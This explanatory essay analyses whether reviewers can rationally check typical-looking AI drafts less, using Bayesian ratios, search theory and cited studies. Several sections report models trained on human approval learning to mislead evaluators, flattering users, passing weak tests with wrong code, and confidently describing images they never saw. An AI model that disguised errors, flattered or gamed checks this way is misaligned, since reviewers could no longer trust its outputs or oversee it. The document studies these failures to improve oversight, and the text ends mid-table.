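# Is it rational to check typical-looking AI outputs less?

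## The reviewer's decision and the numbers behind it

AI systems now write drafts of medical reports, software and other work much faster than people can read them. So the reviewers who check these drafts before anyone relies on them seldom give each one the same care. They tend to look hard at drafts that seem strange and pass quickly over those that look as expected. Researchers who study how people work with automated systems disagree about this habit. Some consider it a reasonable use of limited attention because strange drafts are wrong more often, while others see a bias because many harmful errors look ordinary.

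### One reviewer and too many drafts

Reviewers' work varies a good deal between settings. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists in a 12-hospital health system who could start from an AI-written draft of an X-ray report and correct it. They still looked at every X-ray, spending about 160 seconds on each of 11,980 studies with a draft, compared with 189 seconds without one. For the median chest X-ray, they made about 31 edits per 100 words of draft. When other radiologists scored a sample of 800 reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, they found no difference in clinical accuracy.

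Software review shows what happens when work grows faster than the number of people checking it. Programmers submit changes to shared code as "pull requests", which a colleague is supposed to read before they are merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at one company that had set out to double its output with AI tools. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers did much of the reviewing that humans no longer did. Reversals of merged changes did not become more common, which is mildly reassuring, though He and colleagues warn that this measure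 misses many defects. The counts also don't show whether reviewers checked less when changes looked ordinary or simply when they were busy.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each receive the same AI-drafted one-page brief, with figures taken from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand would take 90 minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes, saving 28 more minutes but passing on the two wrong figures to whoever uses the brief next.

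Each of these reviewers decides many times a day how long to spend on a draft, and any time she spends on one is unavailable for the next. She has to decide before she knows whether the draft is right, based on the kind of task, what she knows about the AI system, and how the draft looks.

### What a finished look does to checking

There is some evidence that an output's appearance matters. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, examined 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, from one week in January 2026 (a footnote gives the year as 2025). AI classifiers marked whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours, such as stating a goal, giving an example or checking a fact.

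In 1,209 of the conversations (12.3%), Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, a finished object such as an app, a piece of code or a document. Users in these conversations gave more direction. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they examined the result less. They were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

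Across the whole sample, users who kept refining a piece of work over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not. This refining was 9.7 percentage points more common in artifact conversations, so on that pattern alone one would expect more questioning when Claude builds something, but there was less.

The study still doesn't isolate the effect of polish, because it compares different kinds of conversation and doesn't vary the look of an output while holding its content fixed. Anthropic offers three explanations and cannot choose between them. Users may assume that work is finished because it looks finished. They may be making things for which factual precision matters less, such as a screen layout. Or they may check the work outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague, so classifiers couldn't detect it.

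Other findings point the same way but also have weaknesses. In the user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on the sources that chatbots cited less than 25% of the time on every platform, yet they were mostly satisfied with the answers. The paper concludes that plausibility often outweighed verification. That is a reasonable guess, but people who were merely in a hurry would also click rarely. In the survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents rated the statement "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false". The average answer was 3.12, close to the middle of the scale, with a wide spread. So respondents were about evenly split on whether they check only what looks wrong.

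### Rates, shares and 10,000 drafts

A *typical-looking output* is one that matches what the reviewer would have expected for such a case before checking it, and an *odd-looking output* is one that does not. The same draft can therefore look typical to a newcomer and odd to a specialist. A polished output can also look odd. For example, a well-formatted report that a patient's lung is missing would surprise any radiologist.

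Two probabilities describe how often outputs are wrong. The *error base rate* is the share of all outputs that are wrong, whatever they look like. The *error rate given the look*, written q, is the probability that an output is wrong given that it belongs to a group of outputs that look alike. Knowing q for each group gives a reviewer a reason to treat some drafts differently from others, which the base rate alone does not provide.

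The *share of errors that look typical* is the number of wrong outputs that look typical divided by the number of all wrong outputs. People often confuse it with the error rate among typical-looking outputs, and much of the dispute about light checking comes from that confusion.

Last, an *escaped error* is a wrong output that passes review. Its later cost is c, and R is the cost of repairing an error that the reviewer finds. Lijo's illustration measures both in working time, with R at 10 minutes and c at 600 minutes, the ten hours it takes to undo a mistake that has already spread.

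Suppose, then, that an AI system writes 10,000 drafts. These numbers are invented, but they are of a believable size.

| How the draft looks | Drafts | Error rate given the look (q) | Wrong drafts | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9,500 | 2% | 190 | 66% |
| Odd | 500 | 20% | 100 | 34% |
| All drafts | 10,000 | 2.9% (the error base rate) | 290 | 100% |

A typical-looking draft is ten times safer than an odd-looking one. Yet about two errors in three look typical.

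Both statements are about the same 190 drafts. The 2% comes from dividing them by the 9,500 drafts that look typical. The 66% comes from dividing them by the 290 drafts that are wrong. Typical drafts supply most of the errors because there are nineteen times as many of them, and nineteen outweighs ten. For the odd drafts to supply half of the errors, they would have to be nineteen times as likely to be wrong, which here means an error rate of 38%. In general,

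share of errors that look typical = (fraction of drafts that look typical × their error rate) ÷ error base rate,

which gives 0.95 × 0.02 ÷ 0.029, or about 0.66.

The formula also shows why the share of errors that look typical is a poor guide to how dangerous a typical draft is. If both error rates stay the same but 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts look odd, the typical group contains 160 errors and the odd group 400, so the share drops to 29%. If only 100 drafts look odd, the share rises to 91%. The share changes with the mix of drafts, but a typical draft is wrong 2% of the time in all three cases.

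The share does affect how much a reviewer can achieve by reading only the odd drafts. Assume that a careful reading always finds the error. A reviewer who reads only the 500 odd drafts catches 100 errors, one for every five drafts, while reading 500 drafts picked at random would catch 14 or 15. But she misses the other 190 errors, and the proportion of wrong drafts in what goes out falls only from 2.9% to 1.9%. To catch half of the 290 errors, she has to find 45 more among the typical drafts. At one error for every fifty drafts, that means reading about 2,250 of them.

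Real data can have this shape too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. The system was run many times on each sentence, and the level of agreement between runs was taken as its confidence. Measured against careful human labels, 87.7% of all the verdicts were right, but only 60.5% of the 280 with the lowest confidence were. It follows that the other 1,638 verdicts were wrong about 7.6% of the time, roughly a fifth of the rate in the low-confidence group, yet contained about 53% of all the errors. A signal can therefore be very informative and still leave most of the errors in the group it marks as safe. The verdicts were sorted by the system's confidence, not by how they looked to a person, so the study does not show whether human expectations sort errors equally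 well.

The argument for checking typical drafts less relies on the ten-to-one ratio, while the usual warning against it relies on the two errors in three that occur in typical drafts. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, for example, gives the popular version of the warning, that made-up answers are easy to catch when they are obvious and the real trouble comes from false answers that sound convincing. That may well be true of the errors that get through, but the warning doesn't include how often a convincing answer is false, which a reader needs to know to decide how much effort to spend checking it. Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude, because typical drafts are ten times safer, that reading the odd ones deals with most of the problem, when in the example it deals with about a third.

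The table gives every error the same weight, although a wrong dose is worse than a misspelt name. If typical-looking errors do more harm on average, because people downstream also miss them, the typical group accounts for more than 66% of the harm.

### The two positions

On one view, reviewers who skim typical-looking drafts are making a trade-off, and often a good one. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system against what a right answer is worth to them. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI helper. Overreliance, meaning agreement with the AI when it was wrong, fell when checking became easier and when accuracy paid more. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Queue & AI*, using a mathematical model of a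 review team as a queue. The reviewer glances at each draft, estimates its risk and passes the low-risk drafts unread, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. The busier the team, the more drafts go through unread. Bartolucci and Vivo stress that they assume no cognitive bias to get this result, but they don't find it comforting, since the hardest cases often arrive during busy periods.

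The other view comes from decades of research on pilots, plant operators and other people who supervise machines. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of that research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), describes two related failures. In automation complacency, people with several tasks at once stop monitoring the automated one properly. In automation bias, people with an imperfect decision aid miss what it misses and follow it when it is wrong. Both failures occur in experts as well as novices. Practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents, systems that take many steps on their own. They cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also argue that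 long use of automation makes people worse at recognising abnormal cases. If they are right, the reviewer gets worse at noticing odd outputs as she comes to depend more on that ability.

The two literatures agree on the facts more than their vocabulary suggests. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, which is when a cost-benefit account predicts less checking. That account has more trouble explaining why complacency resists instruction, because someone who was only weighing time against risk should check more after learning that the aid makes mistakes. The maze experiments show that people respond to costs and rewards, but not that they check the right amount, because someone can check more when the stakes rise and still check far too little at every level of stakes.

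Because of that gap, "rational" needs a fixed meaning. Here it means making the best use of limited time, given the true error rates, the true harm from missed errors and the time checking takes. This is stricter than acting sensibly on one's own beliefs. A reviewer who thinks typical drafts are wrong once in 500 times, when they are wrong once in 50, may skim them in line with her belief and still fall short of this standard. So may a reviewer who has the rates right but ignores the harm from missed errors because it falls on another department. A reviewer who leaves all 9,500 typical drafts unread could be acting rationally if missed errors do little enough harm or checking is slow enough. From here on, complacency means checking less than the best use of time would require. Anyone who accuses a reviewer of complacency has to show that she checks too little, and the fact that she reads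 odd drafts more closely than typical ones does not show this.

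## When a typical look is evidence that an output is right

A reviewer who trusts an output a little more because it looks typical is using its look as evidence, much as a doctor uses a negative blood test. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new information, can be used to calculate how much the look should change that trust.

### The ratio test

Take a pile of outputs, W of them wrong and G of them right. For each right output there are W ÷ G wrong ones, a number called the odds of error. Now keep only the typical-looking outputs. If a fraction t of the wrong outputs and a fraction s of the right outputs look typical, the smaller pile holds W × t wrong outputs and G × s right ones. Dividing one by the other gives

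odds of error among typical-looking outputs = (W ÷ G) × (t ÷ s).

A typical look affects the probability that an output is right only through t ÷ s, the rate at which wrong outputs look typical divided by the rate at which right ones do. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio.

If the ratio is below one, typical-looking outputs are wrong less often than average, so the reviewer has a reason to check them less. If it equals one, a typical look isn't evidence either way, and she should expect typical-looking outputs to be wrong at the base rate. If it is above one, typical-looking outputs are wrong more often than average, so a reviewer looking for errors should start with them.

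The ratio's numerator, t, is the share of errors that look typical. In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts, t is 66%, but 96% of the right drafts also look typical, so the ratio is 0.68.

If the reviewer's expectations are any good, most right outputs will look typical, so s is close to one and the ratio cannot rise far above one. With s at 96%, its ceiling is 1.04. A typical look can therefore be strong evidence that an output is right, but only weak evidence that it is wrong. An odd look can be strong evidence of an error, because few right outputs look odd. When errors come to look typical, the reviewer's main loss is the evidence that odd looks used to provide.

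### Four models and 1,000 bone scans

Suppose 1,000 patients have a bone scan and 50 of them have a fracture. An AI model writes a one-line report on each scan, and the reviewer reads the report before she opens the scan. Since 95% of patients have no fracture, "no fracture" looks typical to her and a reported fracture looks odd. The table compares four invented models.

| Model | "No fracture" reports (typical look) | Fracture reports (odd look) | Error base rate | Ratio |
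|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent: always writes "no fracture" | 1,000, of which 50 wrong (5.0%) | none | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| Cautious: reports 20 of the 50 fractures, no false alarms | 980, of which 30 wrong (3.1%) | 20, none wrong | 3.0% | 1.02 |
| Eager: reports 40 of the 50 fractures and 60 false alarms | 900, of which 10 wrong (1.1%) | 100, of which 60 wrong (60%) | 7.0% | 0.15 |
| Random: reports a fracture in 100 scans picked by chance | 900, of which 45 wrong (5.0%) | 100, of which 95 wrong (95%) | 14.0% | 0.32 |

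With the silent model, every report looks typical, so a typical look gives the reviewer no evidence that a report is right. Each report still has a 5% chance of being wrong, which is the base rate, and she can identify the 50 wrong ones only by checking the scans.

The cautious model is always right when it surprises her, so if she has time to open 20 scans and starts with the surprises, she finds no errors. She would do better to start with the "no fracture" scans, but not by much, because she has to open about 33 of them to find one missed fracture.

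This case is also fragile. If the cautious model raises a single false alarm among the 950 sound bones, one of its 21 fracture reports is wrong. That error rate of 4.8% is higher than the 3.1% among its "no fracture" reports, so the ratio drops below one again. In general, typical-looking reports are riskier only when the number of missed fractures per correct "no fracture" report exceeds the number of false alarms per correct fracture report. When fractures are rare, this requires nearly every fracture report to be correct.

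For the eager model the usual habit works well. Twenty fracture reports contain about 12 errors, while twenty "no fracture" reports contain 0.2 on average. (These counts treat a missed fracture and a false alarm as equally bad, which no hospital would.)

The random model is the worrying case because its ratio looks good. A typical look lowers the suspected error rate from 14% to 5%, but the silent model also has a 5% error rate, as would a reviewer who ignored the AI and assumed that nobody has a fracture. A ratio below one shows that typical-looking outputs are more accurate than the system's average output, but not that the system got any information from the scan.

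### Training on approval

The ratio is not a fixed property of AI systems. Developers change it when they train a model, often without meaning to.

Developers commonly finish a chatbot's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model is trained to predict the ratings, and the chatbot is adjusted until its answers score well. A rater with a few minutes per answer marks it down for the errors she notices, but an answer whose errors she misses gets the same mark as a right one. So the training discourages errors that look odd, and the chatbot can raise its score either by giving right answers or by giving wrong answers that look right.

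It matters a great deal whether training corrects odd-looking errors or only makes them look typical, but you can't tell which happened from the share of errors that look typical. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, that 50 of the wrong ones look odd, and that every right answer looks typical. Then 5.3% of the 950 typical-looking answers are wrong. If training corrects the 50 odd-looking errors, 5% of typical-looking answers are wrong afterwards. If training only makes those errors look typical, 10% are. In both cases, 100% of the remaining errors look typical.

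Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found something close to disguise in the outputs of two small language models they trained, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They rewarded the first using a predictor of human judgments, and the second for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, since people in a pilot study had also relied on a couple of simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

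Training raised the rate at which people approved the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a predictor trained on judgments of this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general chatbot ratings. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers and spent slightly longer on programs after the training than before, so reduced effort doesn't explain the increase.

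The changes in the errors fit the mechanism. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five tests. The wrong programs also contained fewer of the slips that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often, which points to the ratings as the cause rather than this kind of training as such.

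The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had a time limit. Wen and colleagues also measured whether people accepted an output after checking it, not whether it looked typical beforehand. An error that people miss in three minutes of reading probably looked fine at first glance too, but that is an inference.

Later work supports parts of this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the proportion of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including empty rhetoric and unsupported claims. These are faults of style as much as of fact, so the result doesn't give an error rate. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators judging chatbots over three rounds relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser, and accepted well-formed wrong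 answers as credible.

Flattery is perhaps the purest case of an error that looks typical. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes produces the output the user expected, even when the belief is false. According to the summary of earlier research in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), human raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. So this pressure toward flattery has some limit, since extreme flattery stops looking typical.

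Developers can also train a model to agree less with users' false claims. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two versions of Meta's Llama 70B model that differ only in their later training, and the newer one agreed with false claims about a tenth as often. In a second pair, the later training that turned Mistral into Zephyr made such agreement 3.6 times more common. Training on feedback therefore has no single effect on the ratio, and a reviewer cannot assume that the last model's ratio still holds after an update.

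### Filters that catch only the odd errors

Anything that removes errors before review also changes the mix of outputs the reviewer sees. Suppose the hospital using the eager model, with its 40 correct fracture reports and 60 false alarms, adds a program that changes all 60 false alarms to "no fracture". The error base rate falls from 7% to 1%. The "no fracture" reports get no worse, with 10 errors in 960 instead of 10 in 900. But the ratio rises from 0.15 to 1.04, because the remaining errors all look typical and the 40 remaining fracture reports are all correct. A reviewer who still opens the fracture reports first will find no errors in them, where she used to find 60.

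Real filters are less perfect than this but show the same tendency. Many automatic error detectors ask a model the same question several times and flag the answer if the replies disagree. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested these detectors on errors that a model repeats. They took questions a model had answered wrongly, drew 15 more answers to each, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first.

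Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. On science questions answered by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the detector that looks for disagreement scored 0.88 on errors that varied between tries and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A detector trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.92 and 0.79. In larger models, errors that varied were much rarer, while self-consistent ones were about as common or slightly more common.

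The models in that comparison date from 2024, and people may not expect the answers that a model repeats. Still, when a team uses such a detector, most of the errors that the model doesn't repeat are removed before a reviewer sees the outputs. Using a different model as the checker helps. When one model made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another family consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, and adding a second model's activity to the detector raised its score from 0.79 to 0.87.

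Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had already reported a related shift in *Nature* in 2024. In the model families they studied, larger and more heavily trained versions declined fewer questions and more often gave wrong answers that sounded sensible, and human supervisors often missed these errors. Refusals and garbled answers are easy to spot, so when they become rarer, reviewers get fewer warnings, even if overall accuracy improves.

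Software tests are filters too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on short programming exercises, using about three tests per exercise as the reward. Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs from one model family that passed those tests but failed a stricter set of about 105 per exercise. About 48% were truly wrong, and the rest failed for reasons to do with the tests. In two other model families, 45% and 63% were truly wrong. The wrong programs read like honest attempts, with no sign of tricks to fool the tests.

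Zhang's results differ from those of Wen and colleagues on one point. Training did not teach Zhang's models to make more of the errors that weak tests let through. False passes were as common in the first training steps as later, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so scale may explain the disagreement. The disagreement matters less to the reviewer than one might think, because a filter is enough to leave her with many typical-looking errors even if no model learns to mislead her.

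### Answers from what is usual

Even without raters or filters, some systems produce typical-looking errors because they answer from what is usually true. The clearest tests involve vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. If an image shows something unusual and the model gives the usual answer, that wrong answer is the one a reviewer who hasn't looked at the image would expect.

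Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of images, each with one ordinary image and one in which they had changed the number of some feature, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. People counted correctly on 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered images, the models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their replies and some other wrong count in 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of their errors.

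Models did worse when a part was missing than when one had been added. When an animal had lost a leg, for example, they gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when the alteration had added something. A warning that some images were altered raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points, and letting a few of the models reason at length before answering raised it by 3.8 points. Neither came close to closing the gap.

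The images in *CounterCount* are synthetic and most are absurd, but *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) includes a medical case. The researchers replaced the tumour in MRI brain scans with the same tumour as it appears under a different MRI setting, so that it clashed with the surrounding tissue, and asked models whether the scan was consistent. Across this and four non-medical domains, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts reminded the models of the usual answer before asking the question, which makes the test harsher than ordinary use.

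In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. On six standard benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images, because the wording of a question often reveals the answer. On average, the models described the absent image in confident detail more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on a real image, so a reviewer can't tell from the look of such a report that an upload failed.

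Omissions are even harder to see. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four models on 64 radiology cases written as text, each containing a lung nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and the best of the four in 53%. A report that leaves it out still answers the question in full and looks normal. In a smaller trial, a separate AI reviewer with open-ended instructions restored every missing finding. The cases were artificial and other AI models judged the replies, but it is clear enough how a narrow request can produce an answer that omits something important without looking wrong.

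In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) had physicians grade seven leading systems on 32 difficult cases from clinical practice. Failing answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty, which suggests that a reviewer should not wait for hesitant wording before suspecting an error. Because the cases were chosen for being hard, they don't show how often such failures happen in routine work.

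### Where odd-looking outputs are wrong more often

This does not mean that the ratio is usually above one, because altered images are a stress test and reviewers mostly see ordinary cases. We can calculate the ratio for any mixture of altered and ordinary images from Alzahrani and colleagues' averages over all 16 models. Every error on an ordinary image looks odd, because the usual count is right. On an altered image the usual count is wrong, and the right count looks odd to anyone who has not seen the picture.

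| Unusual cases in the pile | Error rate of typical-looking answers | Error rate of odd-looking answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 94% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 2.2% | 78% | 0.19 |
| 20% | 9.6% | 48% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 29.9% | 29% | 1.02 |

It is reasonable to check typical-looking answers less as long as fewer than about half of the cases are unusual, even though the models are strongly biased towards the usual answer. When one case in twenty is unusual, an odd-looking answer is wrong 78% of the time and a typical-looking one 2.2% of the time. The bias greatly lowers the models' scores on altered images but helps them answer correctly on ordinary ones.

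An odd look becomes a weaker warning of error as models get better at ordinary images. Most of the odd-looking errors in that calculation come from ordinary images that the models miscounted, and better models will make fewer of those mistakes. Sonnet 5 already got 96.9% of the ordinary images right. If a model made no mistakes on ordinary images but kept the average performance on altered ones, and 5% of cases were unusual, an odd-looking answer would be wrong 19% of the time instead of 78%. The error rate of typical-looking answers would hardly change, at 2.0%.

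Outside image counting, the detectors that Tan and colleagues tested work at all only because inconsistent answers are wrong more often. Jain and colleagues found that low-confidence verdicts were also wrong more often. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images that did not exist, the diagnoses it made up leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A reviewer who expects most patients to be healthy would rightly be surprised by many of these diagnoses.

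*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this side. It scored AI-written radiology reports against those of radiologists, finding by finding. For comparison, it used a fixed report that called everything normal and was given to every patient without anyone reading the scan, a real-life version of the silent model for bone scans. In 38 of 41 tests on CT scans, the AI systems made significantly more clinically important errors than the fixed report did. The systems found some real abnormalities but added more unsupported ones, so for most of them, an important abnormality reported on a CT scan is more likely to be unsupported than correct. Chest X-ray systems did better, and a few beat the fixed report.

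Corbière and colleagues counted a finding as unsupported if the radiologist's report didn't mention it, and radiologists do leave things out. But to match the fixed report on two of the CT datasets, even the best-placed system would have needed 43% to 69% of its unsupported findings to be acceptable. Abnormalities aren't always surprising, since many people who have CT scans are ill, but some of the errors clearly were. One system, Merlin, reported a past hysterectomy in 84% of the patients in one dataset, and in 86% of those whose radiologist had described a prostate.

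That system also defaulted to the usual answer, but what was usual in its training data did not match what the reviewer considered usual. Errors made this way look typical only to a reviewer who has the same expectations.

Another system in the same study, CT-CHAT, came close to the random model. It reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of the scans where the radiologist had reported it and in 49% of those where the radiologist had not. If 20% of patients have atelectasis, a CT-CHAT report that doesn't mention it is wrong about it 17% of the time, and one that does is wrong 77% of the time. The surprising reports are wrong far more often, so it is sensible to check them first. But someone who assumed that no patient had atelectasis would be wrong 20% of the time, only three points more often than the CT-CHAT reports that don't mention it. For NV-Reason-CT, the two reporting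 rates were 47% and 11%, and on the same assumption its reports that don't mention atelectasis are wrong about it 13% of the time.

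## How much checking is worth its cost

A reviewer who knows that typical-looking drafts are wrong 2% of the time and odd-looking ones 20% of the time may still not know how long to check each. She could give a typical draft a tenth of the time an odd one gets, or none. The best argument for checking typical drafts less is based on a model of checking as a search, which uses mathematics from antisubmarine warfare to calculate when another minute of searching stops being worthwhile.

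### Searching for an error that may not be there

During the Second World War, Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in a US Navy research group studied how to search the sea for submarines. Koopman set out the theory in a confidential report, *Search and Screening* (1946), and later covered the part on dividing search effort in an open journal (Koopman 1957). According to Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986), searchers used the theory to look for a lost hydrogen bomb off Spain in 1966 and for the nuclear submarine *Scorpion* in 1968. Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) became the standard account.

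Koopman assumed that someone who keeps looking, with no better idea of where the target is, has the same chance of finding it in each minute as in the minute before. Suppose that a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. This is the mean search time, and under Koopman's assumption

chance of finding the error within V minutes = 1 − exp(−V/κ).

If κ is 5 minutes and the draft contains an error, she has a 63% chance of finding it within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. In each further five minutes she finds 63% of the errors still unfound, so the gains shrink quickly. If the draft is correct, she spends the same time and finds nothing.

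Lijo applied this law to people checking AI drafts. He assumed that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that a repaired draft is correct and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. She decides how long to check before she starts, and reads for the whole time even if she finds the error early. He also assumed that she knows q, the error rate for drafts that look like the one in front of her. His analysis depends heavily on this last assumption. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) points out that a standard optimal search plan maximises the searcher's estimate of the chance of success, which may differ from the true chance.

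### When another minute stops paying

Before review, the chance that the draft contains an error is q. After the reviewer has checked it for V minutes, the remaining risk, meaning the chance that it contains an error she hasn't found, is q × exp(−V/κ). If κ is 5 minutes, this risk falls by about 18% a minute.

If she continues, she finds the error at a rate of remaining risk ÷ κ per minute. Each find saves c − R, because she pays R for the repair but avoids the later cost c. Another minute of checking therefore saves, on average,

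remaining risk × (c − R) ÷ κ minutes.

It costs one minute, so she should continue as long as the saving is more than one. That is true while the remaining risk is above

q† = κ ÷ (c − R),

the checking threshold. If a draft's error rate is already below q† when she picks it up, she shouldn't check it. Otherwise she should stop when the remaining risk has fallen to q†, and solving q × exp(−V/κ) = q† for V gives the best checking time:

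V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†).

Choosing V to minimize the total expected cost of a draft, V + qR + q(c − R) × exp(−V/κ), gives the same answer. The same trade-off appears in Iida (1984), where a searcher incurs a cost for each unit of time and receives a reward for finding the target. Here, the reward is c − R.

In this formula, the best checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so a draft with a tenth of the error rate needs κ × ln(10), or about 2.3κ, fewer minutes of checking, rather than a tenth of the time. Every draft that she checks at all ends with the same remaining risk, q†, however risky it was at the start. Lijo therefore concludes that a better AI model speeds up the work without lowering the remaining risk, until the model is so good that nobody should check its drafts.

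### The rule applied to 10,000 drafts

In Lijo's illustration, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. Typical and odd drafts in the running example are both wrong more often than that, so she should check both.

At the start, each minute spent checking an odd draft saves about 24 minutes, and each minute on a typical draft saves about 2.4. She should spend 15.8 minutes on each odd draft and 4.3 minutes on each typical one. After 11.5 minutes of checking, an odd draft's remaining risk is down to 2%, so from then on it deserves as much attention as an unchecked typical draft. Richardson describes the same pattern in searches at sea, where the best plan starts around the target's most likely position, searches that area repeatedly and spreads outwards as more search time becomes available.

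Each typical draft needs much less time, but there are 9,500 of them, so they take 680 of the 812 hours of checking, or 84%. The table compares this plan with three simpler ones. The total cost includes checking, repairs and the harm from escaped errors.

| Plan | Hours of checking | Escaped errors | Share of escaped errors that look typical | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 290 | 66% | 2,900 |
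| Only odd drafts, 15.8 minutes each | 132 | 194 | 98% | 2,090 |
| Every draft, 4.9 minutes each | 812 | 110 | 66% | 1,937 |
| Best plan: 4.3 minutes for typical drafts, 15.8 for odd ones | 812 | 85 | 95% | 1,693 |

A reviewer is right to spend less time on typical drafts, because checking every draft equally takes as many hours as the best plan but lets 25 more errors through. If she leaves typical drafts unread, she saves 680 hours of checking, but the extra errors leave her 397 hours worse off overall.

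As the column of shares shows, about 95% of the escaped errors look typical under the best plan, because both groups end with the same remaining risk and 95% of the drafts look typical. Suppose a manager collects a year's worth of missed errors and finds that nearly all of them looked fine. This alone doesn't show that his reviewers were biased, because he would find nearly the same share whether they had followed the best plan (95%) or had never opened a typical draft (98%). He could learn more by dividing the number of escaped errors that look typical by the number of typical drafts, which gives 0.85% under the best plan and 2% if nobody read them.

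These savings depend on having something to sort the drafts by. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested sorting by confidence on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling balances. Four AI models did the work, some with instructions to cite sources and state their confidence. Ahuja calculated how much of the output a person would have to review, starting with the least confident items, to keep the remaining errors below 1% of all items. Without stated confidence, the person had to review everything. With citations and confidence, they had to review 49%, and errors stayed below the limit on new cases in 17 of 20 configurations. The confidence signal was weak, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and only 0.52 for summaries of real filings. So even a weak signal can spare a reviewer a lot of work.

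### Errors that take longer to find

The plan above assumes that errors are as easy to find in typical drafts as in odd ones, which is probably its weakest assumption. A reviewer can see at once that a figure is ten times too large, but has to open the source to find that a draft uses last quarter's figure instead of this quarter's.

The next table keeps the error rate of typical drafts at 2% and changes only the mean search time.

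| Mean search time for typical-looking errors | Threshold (q†) | Best time per typical draft | Escaped errors, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.34% | 3.5 minutes | 32 |
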